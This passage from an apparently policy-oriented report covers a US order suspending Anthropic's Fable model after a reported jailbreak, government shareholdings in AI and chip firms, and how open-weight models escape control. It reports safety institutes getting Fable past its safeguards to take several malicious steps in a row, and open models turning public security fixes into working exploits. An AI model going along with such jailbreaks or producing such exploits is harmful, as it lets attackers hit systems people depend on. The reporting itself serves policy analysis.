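Anthropic argued from the first evening that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its later tests supported this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If Chinese military intelligence could get the same result from a Chinese model, denying it access to Fable would have achieved little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

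Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. But it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The reported finding is awkward for the department because Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

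Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute also found evidence that Fable's safeguards could fail. On 9 June they reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. After two more days of testing, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several malicious steps in a row. It is unclear whether American officials relied on this work, but it was a better reason to worry than Amazon's report. Mayer Brown's lawyers also thought the fear of military use had some basis in what was publicly known about the models.

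### Speed against due process

If a jailbreak let anyone attack a power grid or a bank, a government could not spend weeks on hearings while the model stayed online. Publishing the reasons might also tell attackers where to look. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the White House needs the power to take a model like Fable offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, but that it had no good reason to use that power here. Anthropic also accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

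Urgency is a much better justification for the first night than for the next two and a half weeks. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, officials had time to publish at least a summary of their reasons, hear the company formally and narrow the order to the countries they were worried about. They held daily talks with Anthropic, but customers and the public could not see the evidence being discussed. In the Nexperia case, Dutch judges also acted before hearing the owner, Wingtech, but they gave it a hearing within a week and later published their reasons.

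On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. A month later, Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one. That is a reasonable answer for the military-intelligence regulation, but it does not settle whether the order complied with the 2018 Act.

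The order came with so little explanation that it was hard to tell whether it was motivated by security or by a grudge. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution, and called the result "cartoonish". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its model as something like a weapon.

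The government's treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against the theory that it held a grudge against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the administration's request, and officials did not need to send it a letter. Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not co-operate. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but after the Anthropic order a company could hardly treat the testing as voluntary. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, concluded that the United States now had a licensing regime it did not want to admit to.

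Making an example of one firm is an easy way to influence its rivals, but it gives them no clear standard to follow. A developer that finds a minor jailbreak the day before a release cannot look up whether it is serious enough to bring an order. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the standards and the process. The policy researcher Helen Toner wants the government to regularly assess each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), her reason is that a company can misuse an unreleased model or lose it to an adversary. Regular tests would also give officials evidence before an emergency, so they would depend less on a call from one company's chief executive about another company's product.

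### The cost to allies

The order made no exception for friendly countries. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access to a model they were using for research. A European Commission spokesman accepted that the new models raised security concerns but objected to measures that discriminated against partners.

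The United States also locked out some of the people best placed to fix the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and that such a ban excludes most of their engineers. They overstate the effect, because the order did not cover people who had become American citizens or permanent residents. The order would still have been a serious problem for Anthropic if it had lasted.

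In the longer term, the order may lead allies to look for other suppliers. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control of frontier models with China's control of magnets and Iran's of the Strait of Hormuz. Woodward and Rogoyski use the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid for its own system, Galileo. Frontier models are also expensive to duplicate, so most allies will probably keep using American ones for now, but they have a new reason to have an alternative ready.

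### If the letter had gone to a cloud provider

The Commerce Department achieved this by writing to a model developer rather than to the chipmakers and hyperscalers that supply compute. The order only denied access, so Anthropic could still train new models, and its American employees could keep working with Fable and Mythos. Chatham House makes this point as a criticism, arguing that restricting a model at release does nothing to slow the development of the next one.

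Anthropic also obeyed at once. Its headquarters and most important suppliers are in the United States, and it had just filed for a stock-market listing, so defying a federal order would have been very risky. Officials at the Russian State Bank could go on strike because the new government needed their work, whereas the Commerce Department only needed Anthropic to switch something off.

A letter telling Amazon to remove Fable from its cloud's list of models could have worked just as quickly. Amazon did this within hours when Anthropic asked, and left the other models running. But customers could still have used Fable through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic's own website, so the government would have needed several letters, including one to Anthropic.

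The department could instead have ordered Amazon and Google to stop renting chips to Anthropic. That order would have been much broader, because it would also have shut down Anthropic's older models and its research. Anthropic might then have moved some of its work to CoreWeave or SpaceX until they received similar orders.

A cloud provider would have found it no easier to sort users by nationality. Amazon knows which company pays for an account but not which passports that company's employees hold. The order was so broad mainly because it restricted access by nationality. If Lutnick had instead barred users in China, Russia and the other countries named in the regulation, either Anthropic or the cloud companies could have blocked most of them using location and payment details. Some would have got through by disguising their location, but British hospitals would have kept their access.

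Cloud providers would matter more if a developer refused to obey or was a foreign company renting American chips. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, but warns that stopping an AI agent in one place may leave it running in another.

Neither kind of letter could have recalled Fable if Anthropic had published its weights. The department could have told Anthropic and American websites to stop offering them, but anyone who had already downloaded them could have kept running the model on their own machines. The department might not have had even that authority, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

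## Government shareholdings and the political power of AI firms

The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's two models without owning a share in the company, but it owns about a tenth of Intel, an American firm that designs and manufactures processors. Hilferding thought the Berlin banks drew much of their power from shares, and the Intel case can help show what a state gains from owning shares today.

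### How the government acquired its Intel shares

In August 2025 President Trump attacked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as conflicted and unfit for the job. A couple of weeks later Intel agreed to let the government take a tenth of the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Commerce Department got 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for $8.9 billion. The market price that day was $24.80, which gave the government a paper profit of $1.9 billion.

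The US government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. Notebookcheck traces $5.7 billion to unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants, and $3.2 billion to a Pentagon programme for secure military chips. Intel delivered about two-thirds of the shares immediately. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the rest are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon programme.

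An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026, calling the deal an "extortionary" seizure. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the government moved the case to federal court in April. The timing of the deal gives Paisner a reasonable argument. The president was attacking Intel's chief executive, Tan, and administration officials controlled the company's unpaid grants, so Intel could hardly ignore him. But Intel also gained from the deal, because the government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the resulting profits, and Tan kept his job.

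### Votes promised to the board

The US government's one-tenth stake in Intel carries votes, but the government has promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, with exceptions that protect its own interests. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement that the government gets no board seat and no "governance or information rights". Both Trump and Lutnick described the stake inaccurately. Lutnick told CNBC that the shares would have no votes, and a few days later Trump wrote that the United States "fully owns and controls" them.

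The banks Hilferding described bought shares partly to put their own people on company boards. At Intel, by contrast, the government has promised that it will normally cast its tenth of the votes with the existing directors, which makes it harder for other investors to replace them. The conditions on the earlier grant also gave the government more say over Intel than its shares do.

One part of the deal does affect a business decision. The government holds a warrant, which lets it buy up to another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its manufacturing business. By July 2026 the government's existing shares were worth $42 billion, or about $97 each. At that price the warrant would cost Intel's other shareholders more than $16 billion. That is a strong reason not to sell the factories, and the government obtained this influence without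 a vote or a board seat.

Roytburg counts about 30 such deals, in which the administration has invested $26.7 billion, but the government publishes no single list of them. The president may also have a personal interest, since accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust, but his officials make decisions about subsidies and exports that affect the price of shares he owns.

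### The proposals of 2026

The next proposals concerned AI developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting a public stake to the administration for about a year, and in April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give citizens a share in AI's growth. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He said the arrangement "could be a beautiful thing" and that companies could give shares to the public, but he did not say how many shares or what voting rights they would carry.

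His remarks surprised some of the companies. A source told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic had held no talks with the government about equity (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*). In July, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), Altman wanted the other leading companies to do the same.

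Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a stake ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June, would put half of each large AI company into a public fund. It would cover any firm that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips for them, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That would include Nvidia and the hyperscalers as well as developers. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Because the bill covers both chips and clouds, it is the closest proposal in American politics to Hilferding's seizure of the six banks.

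Companies would pay in new shares. If a company has N shares and the government is to hold a fraction g of the enlarged total, the company must issue:

new shares = N × g ÷ (1 − g)

For a half stake, g is 0.5, so a firm with 100 shares issues another 100. For OpenAI's 5 per cent, it would issue only 5.3. The company keeps its cash, but its existing owners hold a smaller share of the company. Under the Sanders bill, the company would also have to match every share it later issued with one for the fund, which would make selling shares an expensive way for a developer to pay for chips.

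| | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI's suggestion, 2026 | Sanders bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share | About 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Payment | Grants already promised | None: a gift | None: a tax in new shares |
| Votes | Mostly pledged to the board | No published terms | A public commission casts them |
| Board seats | None | No published terms | As many as the votes can elect |
| Status | In force, with a lawsuit filed | Early talks reported in July | Introduced in June |

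The senator's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay out 5 per cent a year, or more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. The source of the cash is less clear. Fast-growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none, and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments. The fund might have to press companies to pay dividends with money they would rather spend on research or computing.

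None of these plans for AI developers is close to taking effect. Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), released in late August, noted that the White House had published no details of its own plan as of July. It also warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that, whatever Congress calls it, taking half a company is a seizure of property and requires compensation.

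### Profits without power, and power without profits

A state can profit from a company without having much say in its decisions, as the American government does through its Intel shares and its cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government instead demanded a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. OpenAI's offer looks more like the Intel deal, because 5 per cent of the votes would rarely decide anything.

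The Sanders bill would give the public both. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose directors, and other shareholders could not sue those directors for putting workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The fund would have half the votes, one short of a majority, but Hilferding thought a third or a quarter was often enough for control. The commission could block any proposal on its own and would need the support of only one other large shareholder to win a vote.

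### If the magnates keep the state

A shareholding is useful to the public only if the officials who hold it can act against the company's wishes. Hilferding doubted that any government under capitalism could do this for long, since whoever dominated the economy would also control the state.

Hilferding thought the magnates' control of the state would bring about its own end. As long as the state had left business alone, workers could overlook which class it served. But when magnates openly used it to get tariffs, weapons and colonies, every worker would see why it should be taken from them. Clerks and small traders, facing higher prices and taxes, would join the workers. Hilferding called it a "historical law" that great upheavals come only when a ruling class has concentrated its power as far as it can.

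If Hilferding was right about control of the state but no upheaval comes, the government could still license chips, order a model offline or vote its shares, but it would do so for the benefit of the leading firms. Export licences could protect them from foreign competitors, a safety order could remove a rival's product, and a public shareholding could become a reason to rescue a failing company. Such a government might look very powerful. The speed of the June order is therefore weak evidence of the government's independence, because a captured state could act just as quickly against a firm without political allies.

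Elections offer a milder remedy than Hilferding's. Voters can remove a government that has become too close to a company, as long as they can see what the government has been doing and the other party is not equally close to the company.

### Money, contracts and access

AI companies have spent heavily on politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, far below Meta's $24 million. Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

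Officials also need what these companies sell. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each for work on AI. When Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, he gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. That is a short time for a large department, so the Pentagon was not locked into using Anthropic, though it could not switch immediately.

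Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) notes that Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, joined a Pentagon policy board in June, and argues that companies are offering shares mainly so that Trump will not attack them. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, raises other possible motives, including government contracts. An industry source told the Washington Examiner that "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you". These explanations differ on whether the government is using the companies or the reverse, and without published terms, it is hard to choose between them.

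Policy has favoured AI and chip companies in some cases and gone against them in others. The administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after the industry protested, and it let Nvidia sell the H20 and then the H200 to China, though Nvidia had to share the revenue. But the government also stopped Anthropic's models against the company's wishes, required licences for chip exports to five more countries and threatened to tax data centres abroad. The bill on tracking chips reached the defence package despite Nvidia's objections.

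On this record, AI companies do not control the state. They also disagree with one another far more than Hilferding expected of capitalist magnates, who he thought would unite behind a policy of expansion. Brockman and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the same elections, and researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, reported the flaw in Fable. Companies can still get their way where they agree, such as on cheap electricity, and a favoured company can get help that its rivals don't.

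The record does show bargaining over one decision at a time. A single licence can be worth billions to Nvidia, so the company benefits greatly from knowing the official who signs it. On 19 June, a week after the order against Anthropic, Trump told Axios that the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). By then he had praised Anthropic for obeying the order, though its customers still did not know what it had done wrong.

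### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public stakes in AI firms want the public to have both money and influence. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products have little reason to object when the public asks for a stake. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think the real issue is whether citizens have any influence over how a few companies change their work and public life. They criticize Trump's deals for avoiding public debate, and point to European companies with government shareholders, such as Volkswagen.

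A minority stake can give a government real power, as it does at Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes, and a special law lets a shareholder of that size block major decisions. The state has often used its position to protect local jobs. But its premier was on the supervisory board when the company's cheating on diesel emissions tests came to light in 2015, and he then sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal to check. He denied that this had softened his criticism, but a regulator would not normally let a company check such a speech.

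Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes public stakes of any size. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who own part of the industry will have to choose which firms and methods to support. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. This is a serious objection to the Sanders bill, which would put directors on the board of nearly every important AI company.

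The objection is less persuasive against a small non-voting stake, which leaves those choices to the company. A few firms also already control most of the compute, and officials already choose among them when they award contracts and licences, so supporters can reply that the alternative to a government stake is not an open market with many competitors.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, raises a related objection to one owner holding shares in competing companies. It says common ownership is generally illegal, which overstates the law. The law it cites bars a person from being a director of two competitors, and large investment funds legally own shares in most of these rivals. The bill tries to address the problem by forbidding the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct. But Sanders says the public must be able to "slow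 it down", and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. If the ban covered an agreement among developers to delay dangerous models, the commission could not use its shares to pursue one of Sanders's main aims.

### Would an owner regulate gently?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but expect public ownership to undermine those aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with shares in Nvidia would want the company to sell more chips as much as any private investor would, and so would have a reason to remove regulations, tolerate harm to users and hold back competitors. They suspect that AI billionaires support the idea because the billionaires expect friendly policies to be worth more than the shares they give up. Zuckerman (2026), in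 *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation.

The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent. The government's 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion, or $13 for each American, which is unlikely to decide a vote in Congress. The Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by $35 billion. That is about $100 a person, enough that constituents would complain to their legislators.

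The Sanders bill gives the commission's directors goals other than profit, which is the best answer to this worry. A director who put safety first would be doing the job properly. But Congress, not the commission, writes the laws, and its members would answer to voters who had come to rely on the payment.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite Norway, where they think the government's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. Instead of government shareholdings, they recommend taxes and a public AI model that private ones would have to compete against. Yet Norway also depends on oil through its taxes, which take 78 per cent of oil companies' profits. A tax on data centres' electricity would likewise raise more money as the industry grew, giving the government a similar, if smaller, interest in that growth. A state that profits from an industry can still regulate it, as Norway has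 done by taxing carbon emissions from its offshore oil fields since 1991.

Their example of public AI is Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions. They admit it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models. Apertus avoids the conflict of interest because the state owns a rival to the companies rather than shares in them, but it would need far more compute to put pressure on OpenAI.

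### A government with too much control

A government that controls a few firms could also become too strong. Two or three developers may soon supply the AI that newspapers, courts and opposition parties use. A government that could direct those developers might watch its critics or cut off their access to AI without needing to pass a law that anyone could vote against. The American Action Forum worries that even directors who did not represent the government would change their votes for fear of retribution.

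Private companies sometimes refuse what a government asks, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. At the height of that dispute, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said the terms contained similar limits. A company's refusal protects the public only if its rivals also refuse. If the government had chosen half of Anthropic's directors, the company might not have refused.

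The Sanders bill has some protections against this. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". But if the president's party led both houses of Congress, it would control the lists. The rule on removal may not protect commissioners either. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection, and Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.

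Supporters can answer that the government already has this kind of power and uses it with less supervision. Lutnick stopped two models with a letter, without public debate, while the commission would at least have to record its votes. The commission would be an improvement if it replaced such letters, but the bill would leave the Commerce Department's powers as they are. The government could then use its directors to influence a company and still threaten it with an order.

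## AI development that escapes the chokepoint

The Commerce Department could take Claude Fable 5 offline because Anthropic and a few cloud companies held every copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. This bears on Hilferding's third condition, dependence. Akimitsu assumes that whoever controls an input no one else can supply also controls the products that need it, and Hilferding assumed much the same about coal and steel. We can test this assumption for AI by asking who could build or run a capable model without the leading American developers and their suppliers.

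### How far the open models trail

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it finds the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

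The lag has varied but has not disappeared. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

Other measurements put the open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, although DeepSeek's own results implied only two months. CAISI used some tests for which DeepSeek had not reported results. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of published school mathematics problems, but on a private programming test it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

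*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because published questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes them a poor test of what it can do with new ones.

Several groups have tested cyber abilities separately because governments worry about them most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. It was almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a lag of four months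 on cyber tasks, and six months overall. Barry tested the newer GLM-5.3 in October for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
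| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These comparisons use closed models that companies have released or shown to testers, and the companies' private models may be further ahead. Distillation probably shortens the lag, because a developer can train on a leading model's answers instead of working out how to produce them on its own.

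### Who uses them

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, publishes weekly counts of the tokens (words and parts of words) that models process. In the week to 22 November 2026, six Chinese models among the top nine handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Not every Chinese model is open, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the platform's ten most used models in August were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

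OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. The figures also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. In Mozilla's broader survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But developers got open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla blames on a lack of good tools.

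Price is a large part of the appeal. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Mozilla's technology chief, who said that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. This advantage may not last. According to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an open model was the best available at 41 per cent of price levels in June but at only 3 per cent by the end of October. Businesses that use open models to save money could therefore return to closed ones, though those that use them because no foreign government can cut them off have less reason to do so.

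### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these options by publishing the weights. People can remove the safeguards from their own copies and pass the copies on.

CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from the website Hugging Face and running it on servers it controlled, without using any of Z.ai's services. If Beijing ordered Z.ai to withdraw the model, CAISI's copy would still work, and so would any copy a criminal had already downloaded.

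Copying a model's weights takes little equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the top open models come to around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger: Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

Even a closed model is hard to destroy with certainty. Developers save intermediate versions during training, which also leaves copies on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a developer who had erased everything could not prove it to a rival government.

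The abilities in question are already serious. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A government could not solve this problem just by contacting Z.ai, the model's developer.

Published weights are dependable for the same reason they are hard to control. British hospitals lost access to Fable in June 2026 because of an American order. A hospital running its own copy of GLM-5.2 would have kept the model, and could also have kept patients' data on its own machines. American officials have so far left open models alone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly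 do not cover them.

### Training a model and running it

Chinese developers still need large numbers of chips to train these models, and controls on American chips and Huawei's limited production make chips hard to get. People who download the finished models need far fewer chips to run them. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few.

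A common rule of thumb helps explain the difference:

operations to train ≈ 6 × N × D

operations for one answer ≈ 2 × N × T

Training a model takes about 6ND operations and generating an answer takes about 2NT, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Training therefore takes about 3D/T times as much calculation as one answer. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and an answer has 1,000, training takes as much calculation as 30 billion answers. The developer also wants to finish within months, so thousands of chips have to work at once, while a user can ask one question at a time.

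A user still needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so at one byte per parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least ten of them. Ten would cost $400,000 at the price Epoch AI assumes, excluding servers and networking. Many companies could afford this, but few individuals could. Some smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models matched frontier performance within a year.

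Renting is cheaper for occasional use. AISI tested models on a simulated attack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. At advertised prices, each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress.

A company still needs many chips to serve millions of people or to run thousands of AI agents for days. Some models also do better when they spend longer on a problem, which takes more computing. A government that controlled the large data centres could therefore limit how widely people used an open model, but it could not stop a small group from running it.

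### The falling cost of a given capability

The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls as researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. Some improvements come from cleaner training data and better training methods, and others come from the design of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the computation of a conventional network of the same size.

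Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is so wide largely because the answer depends on which models one compares. Epoch AI's figures show how much this matters:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
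| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with 86 times less compute, and came within two points of GPT-5 with 11 times less. Both closed models were only about half a year older, so either comparison would imply a yearly efficiency gain well above 60-fold. But a company racing to be first may use far more compute than necessary, which makes a later developer look very efficient by comparison. Measuring progress in methods alone would require comparing the most efficient model from each year, and nobody knows which models those were.

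The measured rate also depends on the test. Methods that help a model solve programming problems may do much less to help it predict ordinary text. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a better algorithm. A model trained on a stronger model's answers has indirectly benefited from the compute behind those answers, and a model that thinks for longer has shifted some of the compute from training to use. Closed developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

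The difference between 3 and 60 matters a great deal for control. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

chips needed = 100,000 ÷ rᵗ

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will drop from 100,000 chips to 1,000 in ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years. That is about 4.2 years if r is 3 and 1.1 years if r is 60.

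| Years from now | Chips needed at 3× a year | Chips needed at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,704 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 1,235 | Fewer than 1 |

The example assumes a constant rate, the same chips and length of training run, and savings that apply in full to a small cluster. It also assumes that the owner of the 1,000 chips knows the new methods, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves. Faster chips would bring the dates forward. The right-hand column is hard to believe after the second year, because a rate measured over a short burst of progress need not continue until one chip can do the work of 100,000. The left-hand column is more plausible, and even on that schedule a government would have only a few years.

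A cluster of 1,000 chips is also much harder to notice. At the power use per chip of Amazon's H100 cluster, 100,000 chips would draw about 125 megawatts and 1,000 would draw little more than one. Part of the argument that compute is easy to govern is that large clusters are visible from space, which would no longer apply to this model.

### Training across many sites

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips sit close together and constantly exchange results over fast connections. Distributed training spreads the work over separate sites, which must exchange much less data because the links between them are slower. Typically, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites average their copies.

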